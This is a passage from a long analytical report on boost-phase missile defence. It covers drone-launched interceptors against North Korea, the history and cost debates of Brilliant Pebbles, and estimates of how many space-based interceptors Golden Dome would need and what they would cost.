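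Even an interceptor that arrives in time may miss. The American Physical Society objects that Garwin and Postol's interceptor burns out after 25 seconds and then coasts, unable to steer, until its front section ignites about half a minute before impact. The Society prefers a motor that burns for 50 seconds, which would reduce its reach by only about 15 km. Garwin conceded in 2022 that the final approach needed more work, because nobody had modelled the effects of sensor errors and delayed responses on his design.

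### Why the idea does not extend to China or Russia

North Korea is an unusually favourable case because it is small and has sea on two sides. *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Arthur and Samanta Roy 2004), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, shows how quickly defence gets harder as the country gets larger. It compared interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit, and did not consider aircraft, but the geometry is the same. One ship in the Sea of Japan with 6 km/s interceptors could cover all of North Korea against liquid-fuelled missiles, even with a release time of 90 seconds. Covering Iran would take two to four sites in surrounding countries and waters. Against solid-fuelled missiles from Iran, 8 km/s interceptors would need seven sites with a release time of 60 seconds, and even 10 km/s interceptors would not be enough with a release time of 90 seconds.

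A Reaper could not carry any of those interceptors. The lightest weighs about 3,100 kg, more than twice the aircraft's payload, and the 10 km/s model weighs 17 tonnes. Defense News' *As missile threats grow, don't give up on boost-phase defense* (2022) suggests that very fast interceptors fired from allied airspace might stop Iranian ICBMs early in flight, but acknowledges that Iran is the harder case.

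China's silo field near Hami, in the country's far west, is about 2,000 km from the nearest sea. A drone's rocket could cover roughly a quarter of that distance before the missile's engines stopped. To cover all of it in the 145 seconds available, the rocket would have to average 14 km/s, nearly twice the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The missile would also be flying north over Mongolia and Russia, away from any drone over the Pacific. The only alternative is to patrol inside Chinese airspace, where a slow drone carrying rockets under its wings would soon be shot down in a war.

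Russia's Siberian bases are similarly remote, and its missiles need not burn for their full time. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, calculates that an ICBM from the nearest Russian base could strike Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. That would limit the reach of a drone's rocket to about 370 km. Frederick Lamb, who also chaired the American Physical Society's study, says one reason Golden Dome moved into orbit is that air-based interceptors cannot arrive in time from safe positions. Satellites can pass over the interior of a large country because air defences cannot keep them out.

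But the short reach has a political advantage. According to the American Physical Society, designers could build a drone patrol that did not threaten Russian or Chinese ICBMs, whereas satellites meant to intercept North Korean missiles would also pass within reach of China's. China would have less reason to build more missiles to counter the drones. It might still object, because the United States could fire several rockets, perhaps dozens, over Chinese territory in response to a single suspected attack. Their upper stages, and any front sections that missed, would come down in China or Russia.

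### Survival near North Korea's air defences

The drones need to patrol close to the coast to reach their targets, but this exposes them to anti-aircraft missiles. North Korea's old S-200 missiles have a maximum range of 250 to 400 km, depending on the type, so in theory they can hit a drone anywhere in the 100 km strip. North Korea also claims a range of 160 km for its more modern KN-06, and it has since tested a newer system.

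Garwin and Postol considered the S-200 the only North Korean air-defence missile able to reach the patrol, and they proposed protecting the drones from it with jamming and decoys. The S-200's radars turn mechanically and are easy to jam from a distance, and each drone could tow a decoy that copies the radar signal and draws the missile to itself. This defence was reasonable against the equipment of 2017 but is less convincing against newer radars. The jamming would also have to work before the war had visibly begun, since North Korea could shoot down the drones minutes before launching its ICBMs.

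Fighters are another danger. Garwin and Postol list 35 MiG-29s among the North Korean aircraft that could in theory threaten the patrol, and a Reaper cannot outrun any of them. The United States would probably have to keep its own fighters nearby in a crisis, which would add to the cost. With only five drones on station, losing two would remove 40% of the rockets. Replacements could arrive within hours from bases in South Korea or Japan if those bases were still working.

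### The cost of constant patrol

Garwin and Postol calculated the cost of keeping one Reaper on station using a price of about $5,000 per flying hour. Including flights to and from its station, a full day of cover takes 28.8 flying hours and costs $144,000. Over ten years this comes to $525 million. Five stations would cost $2.6 billion, and ten Reapers at $20 million each would add $200 million. The total of $2.8 billion leaves out the rockets, their development and any escort.

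The Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* (2021) gives much higher figures for a standing patrol against North Korea with F-35 fighters. The patrol would cost $25 billion to $40 billion to set up and another $10 billion to $20 billion a year to operate. These figures are higher mainly because they assume 30 to 60 aircraft in the air at all times, compared with Garwin and Postol's five.

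The cost also depends on the type of aircraft. An F-35 can stay on station for only 2.4 hours per flight, and Garwin and Postol estimate that keeping one on station continuously would cost $4.39 billion over ten years, more than eight times as much as a Reaper. If 30 to 60 Reapers replaced the F-35s, the patrol would cost $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion a year. The budget office agrees that a cheaper aircraft could substantially reduce operating costs. It also found that in most other cases, especially against medium-sized and large countries, a complete defence in peacetime would be impossible because the aircraft would have to fly too close to the launch sites or inside the country's airspace.

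The American Physical Society pointed out in 2025 that nobody had studied how many drones the patrol would need against either one liquid-fuelled ICBM or ten. Five drones seems low, since it allows for no breakdowns or losses, but even ten drones would cost far less than the budget office's F-35s. Garwin and Postol would buy two drones for every one on station, whereas a constellation needs hundreds of satellites for each one within reach, a number known as the absentee ratio.

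Adding missiles would still be cheaper than defending against them. The Society estimates that an additional ICBM would cost about $20 million, based on an American model. Matching it with another station, including two Reapers, would cost $565 million over ten years, or 28 times as much. If the defenders fired only one rocket at each missile, a station could handle two missiles and the ratio would fall to 14.

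### No visible programme in 2025 or 2026

In 2018 the House Armed Services Committee drafted a provision requiring the Pentagon to commission a feasibility study by July 2019, which had to include at least a review of Garwin and Postol's paper. The provision also required the Missile Defense Agency to develop boost-phase interceptors for aircraft or ships. The Pentagon's 2022 review of missile defence left out boost-phase interception. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2023) called for a similar drone system, designed by Leonard Caveny, a former science director of the Pentagon's missile defence organisation.

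There is no public sign that anyone was building or funding such a system in 2025 or 2026. In February 2025, the American Physical Society was still describing what engineers would need to develop if a government decided to go ahead. The announced Golden Dome funding for boost-phase weapons has gone to satellites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the Pentagon has not disclosed which platforms the programme will include, so a secret or very small drone project remains possible.

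Such a drone would cost far more than the interceptor drones used in Ukraine. One unarmed Reaper costs as much as 4,000 to 6,700 of them at the price Zelensky gave, $3,000 to $5,000 each. Each rocket may cost more than the aircraft carrying it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that developing two types of airborne interceptor, building 350 of each and fitting them to the F-35 would cost $15 billion to $20 billion, an average of $21 million to $29 million per interceptor. Operating five Reaper stations for a year would cost about $260 million, enough to buy 53,000 to 88,000 interceptor drones, more than half of what Ukraine made in 2025.

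## Brilliant Pebbles, the American plan for small orbital interceptors

The orbital interceptors in the Golden Dome plan closely resemble Brilliant Pebbles, a design that the Pentagon took up in 1987 and abandoned in 1993. It was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme against Soviet missiles that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983 and critics called Star Wars. Physicists argued at the time over what the Pebbles would cost and whether the Soviet Union could defeat them for less. Launches have become cheaper since then, which changes some of the numbers, but the orbital geometry is the same.

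### From large satellites to single interceptors

The first SDI plan, which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved in September 1987, included several hundred satellites that would each carry about ten interceptors. Engineers called these satellites garages. Ground-based interceptors would target the warheads that got past the space-based ones. By October 1988 the whole system was expected to cost $69.1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Scaled-Down Look of Star Wars*.

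*The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) explains that a garage was an easy target because a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy it and all the interceptors inside. SDI's managers tried to save money by moving most of the sensors to separate tracking satellites, but there would be only 18 of these, and Lieutenant General George Monahan, who took over the programme in 1989, called them "fat, juicy targets".

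Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, proposed making every interceptor its own satellite, with its own sensors and computer. An anti-satellite weapon could then destroy only one interceptor at a time, and the others could work without it. Wood thought engineers could build the interceptors largely from the kind of electronics found in video cameras and office workstations, for as little as $100,000 each. He considered 7,000 a reasonable number, though the worst imaginable Soviet attack might require 100,000.

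Without central control, Pebbles would sometimes choose the same target, so the constellation would have to be larger. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, judged in 1989 that the extra Pebbles would probably cost less than a central control system, which would also be hard to defend. JASON found no obvious technical obstacle to the design, but warned that commercial electronics might fail near nuclear explosions and that Soviet countermeasures were a serious threat.

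The Heritage Foundation's *Brilliant Pebbles*, published in January 1990, correctly argued that the Pebbles would be harder to destroy than the earlier "garages", satellites that each housed several interceptors. That comparison does not show whether an opponent could afford to shoot down the Pebbles.

### A 40 kg interceptor

The Pebbles would circle the Earth in several rings about 400 km up, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. A protective housing, or "life jacket", would supply each one with power, communications and temperature control. After detecting a missile launch and receiving permission from a human commander, the Pebbles would allocate the targets among themselves. Each Pebble assigned a target would then shed its life jacket, fire its engine and steer into the missile.

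The interceptor was to weigh about 40 kg. One estimate that Lair and colleagues cite gives just over 1 kg for the optics and computer, 4.5 kg for the propulsion system and 19 to 34 kg for fuel, with another 9 kg for the life jacket. Most studies assumed that such an interceptor could reach 6 km/s. The rocket equation shows what this required. If the exhaust leaves the engine at 3 km/s, a typical value for small rockets that burn hydrazine with an oxidiser, the heaviest version gains

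3 km/s × ln(39.5 kg fuelled ÷ 5.5 kg empty) = 5.9 km/s.

The speed of 6 km/s depends on the Pebble's very low empty weight. The physicist David Wright estimated in 2026 that a modern kill vehicle would weigh 30 kg without fuel or tanks. With the same 34 kg of fuel, a vehicle of that weight would gain only 2.3 km/s. The Pebble that Livermore built for a flight test in 1992 weighed 30 kg and was meant to reach 2 km/s, so a Pebble of the planned weight probably could not have reached 6 km/s.

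### What a Pebble would cost

The first phase of the system was to have about 4,600 Pebbles. A joint review by the SDI organisation and the Air Force in 1989 found that using them instead of garages would cut the cost of that phase from $69 billion to $55 billion. The Heritage Foundation claimed the saving could be as much as $44 billion. The official plan still included ground-based interceptors and $13 billion for surveillance and tracking satellites, so the Pebbles would not have replaced most of the system.

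Estimates of the price of one Pebble varied by a factor of about 100, mainly because they included different things. The 1991 figures below come from a GAO report that Lair and colleagues cite. Henry Cooper, who ran SDI from 1990, gave the highest figure, for a smaller constellation of 1,000 Pebbles.

| Estimate | Price per Pebble | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wood, 1988 | $100,000 | the interceptor, in mass production |
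| GAO, 1991 | $540,000 | interceptor and life jacket |
| GAO, 1991, with other fees | $1.4 million | the same, plus facilities, management and contract fees |
| Wood, 1990 | $1.1–1.4 million | the complete satellite, without launch |
| First-phase budget, 1990 | $3.7 million | $12 billion for 4,614 Pebbles and $5.3 billion for launches |
| Cooper | $11 million | building, launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement |

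Cooper's figure is the most useful for comparing Pebbles with other defences, because a constellation works only as long as somebody pays to maintain it. Wood's own estimate rose more than tenfold in two years, before any Pebble had flown.

### Three flights and a stop-work order

In April 1989 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney told Congress that SDI would fall two years behind if the Pebbles did not work out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?*. In the first flight test, on 25 August 1990, a rocket carried a Pebble's sensors and computer to a height of 200 km, where they were supposed to track the rocket's burning upper stage. An explosive bolt fired too early, the protective nose cover tore away the radio equipment, and the engineers lost contact after 81 seconds.

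A second flight, in April 1991, had similar aims. Baucom describes the failed tests in detail but does not give the result of this one. The third, on 22 October 1992, was meant to fly a Pebble to within 10 metres of a target without hitting it. The booster began to break up, and safety officers destroyed it 55 seconds after launch. Neither failure was caused by the Pebble, but the programme ended without any attempt to hit a missile with one.

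By then, the Soviet Union no longer existed. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush had already reduced SDI's aim to stopping small attacks, for which about 1,000 Pebbles were supposed to be enough. Democrats in Congress objected that weapons in orbit would violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which allowed each side only a small ground-based defence. In late 1991 Congress passed a law that excluded Pebbles from the first system the United States would deploy, but it promised generous funding for research on them. In April 1992 Senator Sam Nunn accused Cooper of spending money on Pebbles that Congress had intended for a ground-based site. The GAO had just reported that SDI's estimates of how well the Pebbles would work rested on computer simulations with many untested assumptions.

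Congress cut funding for orbital interceptors from $465 million to $300 million a year, and President Bill Clinton's administration cut Brilliant Pebbles further. The Pentagon ordered all work to stop on 1 December 1993, citing budget cuts and expressing regret given the progress made.

Clementine, a probe launched in January 1994, carried cameras and sensors developed for the Pebbles into space. It used them to take almost 1.8 million pictures of the Moon, and it completed one full orbit without control from the ground. A computer fault later made it burn all its remaining fuel. Cooper said Clementine had proved nearly all of the Pebbles' equipment and software in space. The mission was good evidence that the sensors worked, but the probe weighed 424 kg with fuel, about ten times as much as a Pebble, and it did not have to chase a missile.

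### Canavan and Teller against Garwin

In 1990 the journal *Nature* published a dispute about whether Pebbles would be worth their cost. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, argued in April that the system would be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding interceptors would cost the United States less than adding missiles would cost the Soviet Union. They proposed a trial constellation of 100 Pebbles for $1 billion. Earlier that year, *Survivability and Effectiveness of Near-Term Strategic Defense* (Canavan and Teller, 1990) had compared several designs and found light, self-reliant interceptors the most effective.

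The Nature article assumed that Pebbles had 600 seconds to reach an SS-18, the largest Soviet ICBM. Richard Garwin, who later helped design the Airborne Patrol, replied that the Soviet Union already had faster-burning missiles and could build single-warhead missiles that burned out in 100 seconds and weighed only 5% more than slower ones.

A simplified calculation shows why this mattered so much. Suppose that Pebbles are spread evenly around the Earth, fly at 6 km/s and need a release time of 30 seconds. The absentee ratio is then the Earth's surface area divided by the area that a Pebble can reach:

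4 × (6,371 km)² ÷ reach².

The table is based on a cost of $2 million for each Pebble in orbit. All the missiles are assumed to take off at once from one area, so each additional missile requires another Pebble within reach.

| Missile and deadline | Time after launch | Reach | Pebbles per missile | Cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, last warhead released (Canavan and Teller) | 600 s | 3,420 km | 14 | $28 million |
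| SS-18, 100 s after engines stop | 345 s | 1,890 km | 45 | $91 million |
| SS-18, engines stop | 245 s | 1,290 km | 98 | $195 million |
| Topol (solid fuel), engines stop | 180 s | 900 km | 200 | $400 million |
| Garwin's fast-burning missile | 100 s | 420 km | 920 | $1.8 billion |

*ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles* (Speed, 1990) estimates that a Soviet ICBM probably cost $50 million to $100 million. At that price, the defender spends less than the attacker if there are 600 seconds to intercept the missile, as Canavan and Teller claimed, but at least 18 times as much if there are only 100 seconds.

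The assumption of an even spread makes the table somewhat too pessimistic, because real orbits would put more Pebbles over the latitudes of the Soviet bases. Speed uses an estimate that 1.1% of the Pebbles would be within reach of a missile that burns for 180 seconds, about twice the share in the table. Halving all the costs would help against the SS-18, but a defence against the fast-burning missile would still cost at least nine times as much as the missile.

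Garwin was closer to right about how much time interceptors would have. The 600-second figure included the period after the engines stopped, when the SS-18's upper stage was releasing its ten warheads one after another. Lair and colleagues calculate from data on a Russian space rocket based on the SS-18 that its engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. They point out that a hit at 595 seconds would leave nine of the ten warheads on course. Garwin's estimate of 180 seconds for the Topol was also close to the 186 seconds in later Russian data.

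The Soviet Union would still have needed many years to replace its slower missiles, and Russia still has some SS-18s. Pebbles might therefore have been useful against part of the Soviet force for a time. Canavan himself did not expect them to stop everything. He calculated in *Average Deployments Versus Missile and Defender Parameters* that orbital interceptors could efficiently remove about half of the warheads in an attack by heavy missiles. Removing the next 30% would be half as efficient, and removing another 10% after that could double the size of the constellation.

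### Roger Speed's ratio of 40 to 1

The Soviet Union could have attacked the Pebbles instead of building faster missiles. Roger Speed examined this option in March 1990 at Livermore, the laboratory where Wood had invented the Pebbles. He considered small ground-launched rockets that would destroy satellites by hitting them.

An anti-satellite rocket only has to reach the satellite's height, while the satellite must also travel fast enough to stay in orbit. At 500 km, the rocket that puts a satellite into orbit must weigh about seven times as much as one that lifts the same load straight up. Speed estimated the price of an anti-satellite weapon at $250,000, then doubled it to be cautious. For a Pebble, he added about $670,000 for launch to Wood's price, which gave roughly $2 million.

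Before launching their ICBMs, the attackers would have to destroy only the Pebbles within reach of the missile bases. Speed assumed that these made up 10% of the constellation, including Pebbles that could hit only the upper stage after the engines had stopped. He also assumed that every anti-satellite weapon hit its target and that the Pebbles had no defences. The cost exchange was then

$2 million ÷ (0.1 × $0.5 million) = 40.

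The Soviet Union could open a gap in a $20 billion constellation of 10,000 Pebbles by destroying 1,000 of them for $500 million, a ratio of American to Soviet spending of 40 to 1. If the Pebbles had to hit missiles before the missiles' engines stopped, only 1% or 2% of the Pebbles would be within reach, and the ratio would rise to between 200 and 400 to 1. If the Soviet Union instead shot Pebbles down one by one in peacetime and the United States kept replacing them, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1, because each side would be paying for one weapon at a time.

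The same method gives a ratio of 400 to 1 for garages with ten interceptors each, if each interceptor cost as much as a Pebble. Wood's design was therefore much better than the garages but still poor value.

The assumption that every shot hits favours the attacker, but if half of the weapons missed, the ratio would still be 20 to 1. The price of the weapons matters more. Russia and China have since tested ground-launched anti-satellite weapons that are probably far more expensive than Speed's, according to Lair and colleagues. If each weapon had cost $20 million in 1990 prices, the two sides would have spent the same.

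### Defending the Pebbles

A Pebble that detected an approaching weapon could change course, but Speed thought Soviet radars would notice the change in time to redirect the weapon. His price already included a rocket 3.5 times as large as necessary, which left room for extra steering fuel.

Decoys were more promising, because if a Pebble released them only when it came under attack, the attackers would have little time to tell them from the Pebble and might have to shoot at every object. If each Pebble carried 45 decoys of about half a kilogram, the two sides would spend equal amounts, but the attackers would still destroy every Pebble within reach. Each Pebble would need about 110 such decoys for half of those within reach to survive an attack by an opponent who spent as much as the United States. If the decoys weighed 1 kg, each Pebble would need 185, and launching them for 10,000 Pebbles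 would cost over $27 billion, more than the Pebbles themselves.

The attackers could also defeat the decoys cheaply. They could fire a dummy weapon in peacetime, wait for the Pebble to release its decoys, and use radar to find the real satellite over the following days. Light decoys slow down faster than a Pebble in the thin air at that height, so radar could tell them apart.

Speed also considered putting small rockets in orbit to shoot down the approaching weapons. The rockets would need to be almost as sophisticated as the Pebbles and would cost about as much. He concluded that none of the defences was clearly worth its price, but said a more detailed study might reverse that result.

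Canavan was more optimistic in *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability*. He agreed that Pebbles were among the satellites most at risk, but thought countermeasures would weaken weapons that relied on a direct hit. So the two physicists differed mainly over how well Soviet sensors could pick out a Pebble, which neither could test.

### What has changed since 1990

Launching satellites has become much cheaper. Speed's launch price was $6,700 a pound, or about $36,000 a kilogram in today's money. SpaceX now charges about $4,200 a kilogram on its Falcon 9 rocket, less than an eighth as much. Satellites are also now routinely mass-produced. SpaceX's Starlink internet network has about 10,500, more than twice the number of Pebbles in the first phase, so building and controlling thousands of satellites is less of an obstacle than it was.

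Heavier designs offset much of the saving from cheaper launches. Launching a 45 kg Pebble in 1990 would have cost about $1.7 million in today's money, while launching the 715 kg satellite that Lair and colleagues consider realistic for a 4 km/s interceptor would cost $3 million at SpaceX's current price. Even free launches would have cut the Pebble's price in Speed's calculation only from $2 million to about $1.33 million, and the ratio from 40 to 27.

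The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, which removed the legal barrier to space-based interceptors. But the absentee ratio still depends on how long the missiles burn, and rockets launched from the ground still have the same advantage over satellites.

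## How many space-based interceptors Golden Dome would need, and what they would cost

An interceptor in low orbit is nearly always out of range when a missile is launched, so Golden Dome would need many interceptors to keep enough within reach, as Brilliant Pebbles would have. The number depends mainly on how long the missile burns, how soon the defender fires and how fast the interceptor flies. The total cost also depends on the price of each satellite, which varies most among public estimates.

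### The absentee ratio

The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within reach of a launch. In the simplified calculation for Brilliant Pebbles, this ratio was the Earth's surface area divided by the area that one interceptor can cover. A better estimate replaces the Earth's surface area with the area that the satellites pass over.

If the satellites' orbits are tilted at 42.9° to the equator, they never go further north than 42.9°N, the northern edge of North Korea, or further south than 42.9°S. The band between those latitudes has an area of

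4π × (6,371 km)² × sin 42.9° = 347 million km²,

about two thirds of the Earth's surface. Most of it is ocean or friendly territory, but every orbit circles the centre of the Earth, so a satellite that passes over North Korea must also pass over the South Pacific.

Lair and colleagues, who work at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, apply this method to a North Korean base with four mobile launchers. With a 100-second missile, a release time of 30 seconds and a speed of 4 km/s, the interceptor has a reach of 280 km and can cover

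π × (280 km)² = 246,000 km².

Dividing 347 million by 246,000 gives an absentee ratio of about 1,410. Each missile needs its own interceptor, so stopping four launched together takes 4 × 1,410 = 5,640 satellites. The institute's table has 5,646, because it uses a slightly larger radius for the Earth. At the institute's prices, this constellation would cost $24.3 billion to put up and $4.9 billion a year to maintain, since about a fifth of the satellites would fail or fall out of orbit every year.

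The result is an average, so at some moments five interceptors would be within reach of the base and at others only three. Guaranteeing a minimum number at all times would take more interceptors. David Wright's *Space-based Missile Defense* describes a layout with one satellite per 400,000 km² at 25° latitude, where each satellite must be able to cover a circle of 785,000 km² to leave no gaps. About half of the coverage is therefore overlap. Satellites are closer together near the northern and southern edges of the band of latitudes they cover, which helps against North Korea.

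The institute's calculation also favours the defender by assuming that the interceptor reaches full speed at once and does not have to change height. If the interceptor instead accelerates at 15 g, as Wright assumes, and the missile burns out 200 km below the satellites, the interceptor can fly 226 km in the 70 seconds available. The descent leaves it a sideways reach of only 104 km, so intercepting the same four missiles would require about 40,000 satellites. For a missile that burns for 170 seconds and climbs to within 100 km of the satellites, these corrections increase the number of satellites by less than a third. The institute's figure of 5,646 is therefore close to a lower limit for very fast-burning missiles, but its method works reasonably well for slower ones.

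### Longer burns and faster interceptors

The next table shows how the constellation changes with each assumption. The rows for missiles that burn for 100 seconds come from the institute, and the other rows apply its formula to different burn times.

| Missile's burn time | Release time | Interceptor's speed | Reach | Satellites per missile | Satellites for four missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
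| 60 s | 30 s | 4 km/s | 120 km | 7,670 | 30,700 |
| 100 s | 45 s | 4 km/s | 220 km | 2,290 | 9,141 |
| 100 s | 30 s | 4 km/s | 280 km | 1,410 | 5,646 |
| 100 s | 15 s | 4 km/s | 340 km | 960 | 3,830 |
| 100 s | 30 s | 6 km/s | 420 km | 630 | 2,510 |
| 100 s | 30 s | 8 km/s | 560 km | 350 | 1,413 |
| 170 s (Hwasong-18) | 30 s | 4 km/s | 560 km | 350 | 1,413 |
| 289 s (Hwasong-15) | 30 s | 4 km/s | 1,040 km | 100 | 413 |

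The area an interceptor can reach grows with the square of the distance it can fly, so doubling either its speed or its flying time cuts the constellation to a quarter. North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, which leaves an interceptor 140 seconds to fly, instead of the 70 it would have against a missile that burns for 100 seconds. Defending against four Hwasong-18s would take about 1,400 satellites, and against four of the older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15s only about 400. The institute's headline figure of "over 5,000" is for the 100-second missile, which North Korea does not have. Lair and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose 100 seconds to show how much burn time matters.

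A faster interceptor needs a heavier rocket. The institute estimates that the satellite would weigh 715 kg with a 4 km/s interceptor, 1,835 kg at 6 km/s and 5,420 kg at 8 km/s. The first set of satellites against the 100-second missile would cost $22.6 billion at 6 km/s, slightly less than at 4 km/s, but $34 billion at 8 km/s. These figures understate the cost of the faster designs, because the institute prices every interceptor at $1.3 million before launch, whatever its speed.

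China's silos are a much larger problem. The field near Hami has 110 of them, and the institute assumes that their missiles burn for 190 seconds. With a release time of 30 seconds and 4 km/s interceptors, the defender would need 27,319 satellites, about 2.6 times as many as Starlink has, and the first set would cost $118 billion. This may still be too few, because another field of 120 silos, near Yumen, is only about 400 km from Hami, which is less than the interceptors' reach. If China launched from both fields at once, the same interceptors would have to intercept about twice as many missiles.

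Lair and colleagues calculate that 2,646 satellites costing $11.4 billion could cover 34 silos for Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat. (Their text puts a constellation twice that size at about $4 billion, which contradicts their table.) They allow the interceptor to arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when the missile may have released most of its warheads. If the interceptor has to arrive before the engines stop, the formula gives about 5,500 satellites.

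### The budget office's 7,800 satellites

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system with the capabilities in Trump's executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors make up 60% of that. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many weapons it plans to buy, so the office based its estimate on its own design, which it called "one illustrative approach", according to Hussein (2026).

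Its constellation has 7,800 satellites and can engage ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, an example the office itself gives, then 20 must always be within reach, and the absentee ratio is

7,800 ÷ 20 = 390.

The orbits run nearly over the poles, so the satellites cover almost the whole Earth, and a ratio of 390 implies a reach of about 645 km. An interceptor flying at about 4 km/s would have that reach against a missile that burns for three minutes if it were released 15 seconds after the missile's launch. Lair and colleagues also conclude from their own modelling that the office assumed a release time of around 15 seconds. If the same interceptor were released after 45 seconds, the constellation would need nearly 12,000 satellites.

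Each satellite would cost $22 million on average and last five years, according to passages of the office's report reproduced in The War Zone. Maintaining a constellation of 7,800 would require launching nearly 1,600 replacements a year, and about 30,000 satellites over 20 years. Four sets of 7,800 at $22 million per satellite come to $686 billion. The office estimates the total acquisition cost at $723 billion, so the remainder presumably covers development. Operating the constellation would add $1 billion a year, bringing the 20-year total to $743 billion.

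For that money, the United States could fully engage an attack by a country like North Korea, or a small one by Russia or China. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the system. Without the space-based interceptors, the total would fall to $448 billion, according to KTVU's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects*, but the system would no longer meet the executive order's requirements.

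### Why the estimates are so far apart

The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion. This estimate covers about ten years instead of 20, but it is supposed to include the entire programme, with sensors and ground-based interceptors. Over ten years, the budget office's constellation would need two sets of satellites, costing $343 billion. The first set alone would cost $172 billion, leaving $13 billion of the Pentagon's estimate for everything else.

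The budget office offers two explanations, and both may be true. The Pentagon may be planning a much smaller system than the executive order describes, or it may expect to pay for some of the weapons from other accounts, such as the armed services' missile budgets. The $10 billion increase over Trump's original figure of $175 billion paid for more space systems, according to The Washington Times (2026), but it would buy only about 450 satellites at the budget office's price.

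General Guetlein, the head of Golden Dome, gave lawmakers a different explanation, that outside analysts "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). This is not a convincing criticism of the budget office's $22 million for a complete satellite, which is already less than the cost of comparable existing hardware. The Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptor, which also works above the atmosphere, costs almost $30 million, and a kill vehicle for the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California cost about $60 million in today's money. If the Pentagon spent half of its $185 billion on 7,800 satellites and one set of replacements, each satellite would have to cost less than $6 million, including launch and its share of development.

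The institute's constellation against North Korean missiles costs $24.3 billion, about a thirtieth of the budget office's $743 billion. The budget office's satellites cost five times as much each, it buys four sets of them instead of one, and each set is 1.4 times as large. The number of satellites per set gets most of the attention, although it is the smallest of these three differences. Multiplied together, the three make a factor of 28, which explains almost all of the gap.

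The price per satellite matters most, and the institute deliberately uses a low estimate in the defender's favour. Its figure of $1.3 million for an interceptor is a 1991 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, adjusted for inflation, which Lair and colleagues call the extreme low end. Launch adds $3 million. The total excludes development and operating costs. At $22 million per satellite, keeping the institute's 5,646 satellites in orbit for 20 years would cost $497 billion.

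The table compares the estimates on the same basis, assuming four sets of satellites over 20 years. The last row shows a proposal by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, with Wright's estimate of its long-term cost.

| Constellation | Satellites | Price of each in orbit | First set | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles | 5,646 | $4.3 million | $24 billion | $97 billion |
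| Institute, 34 Russian Sarmats | 2,646 | $4.3 million | $11 billion | $46 billion |
| Institute, 110 Chinese silo missiles | 27,319 | $4.3 million | $118 billion | $471 billion |
| Budget office, 10 ICBMs with two shots at each | 7,800 | $22 million | $172 billion | $743 billion |
| Booz Allen, number of missiles not stated | 2,000 | about $10 million | $25 billion with development | $85–105 billion |

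### Wright's objection to the 80 kg interceptor

Booz Allen's design, Brilliant Swarms, would consist of 1,000 to 2,000 satellites that find missiles, share the data and ram the missiles. Each satellite would weigh only 40 to 80 kg. In *Brilliant Swarms Is a Space-Based Missile Defense System*, the company says the design would significantly improve the chances of stopping missiles in their boost, ascent and midcourse phases. The ascent phase is the short period after the engines stop when a missile releases its warheads and decoys.

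Wright calculated that the kill vehicle, the part of such a satellite that hits the missile, would weigh 30 kg without fuel, including 6.6 kg of sensors and 14.5 kg of steering thrusters and their controls. Several technical studies agree that a kill vehicle in orbit must be able to change its own velocity by 2.5 km/s to hit a burning missile reliably, because the missile can swerve. The fuel and tanks for this, calculated with the rocket equation, would raise the kill vehicle's weight to 95 kg, more than that of Booz Allen's entire satellite.

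The satellite also needs a booster to carry the kill vehicle out of its orbit, and the weight of the booster depends on how far apart the satellites are. Booz Allen described groups of five, with 20 groups in each of 20 orbits. To leave no gaps above 25° latitude, which takes in nearly all of China and Iran, each interceptor would have to reach 950 km. Against a missile that burns for three minutes, with 30 seconds for a decision, it would have 100 seconds to cover that distance. This is impossible at 15 g, because an interceptor that accelerated all the way would cover only 735 km. If the defender fires without taking time to decide, the interceptor can just reach the missile, but the satellite would weigh almost 20 tonnes.

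Spacing the same 2,000 satellites evenly reduces the required reach to about 500 km. Each satellite would then weigh 855 kg if no time were allowed for deciding whether to fire, or 2,490 kg if 30 seconds were allowed. But this layout leaves only one interceptor within reach of some launch sites, so two missiles fired together would defeat it. Restoring the groups of five at this spacing would take 10,000 satellites.

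Wright also tested a compromise, a 240 kg satellite with a reach of 150 km. If evenly spaced, 2,000 of them would cover 23% of the sky at 45° latitude, and closing the gaps would take about 14,000. Wright argues that partial coverage is useless because an opponent can track the satellites and launch through a gap. This is correct for a planned attack, since a satellite crosses a circle 300 km wide in about 40 seconds and the attacker would rarely have to wait even a minute. Partial coverage would still give some protection against an accidental or unauthorised launch, because nobody would have timed it to pass through a gap.

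Wright's weights could be somewhat too high. A kill vehicle built only for the boost phase could leave out the infrared sensor for cold targets, which would save about 3 kg and reduce the fuelled weight by roughly 10%. But past hardware suggests Booz Allen's figure is far too low. In 2007 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency launched NFIRE, a satellite that tested sensors for boost-phase interception. It weighed 494 kg even without an interceptor.

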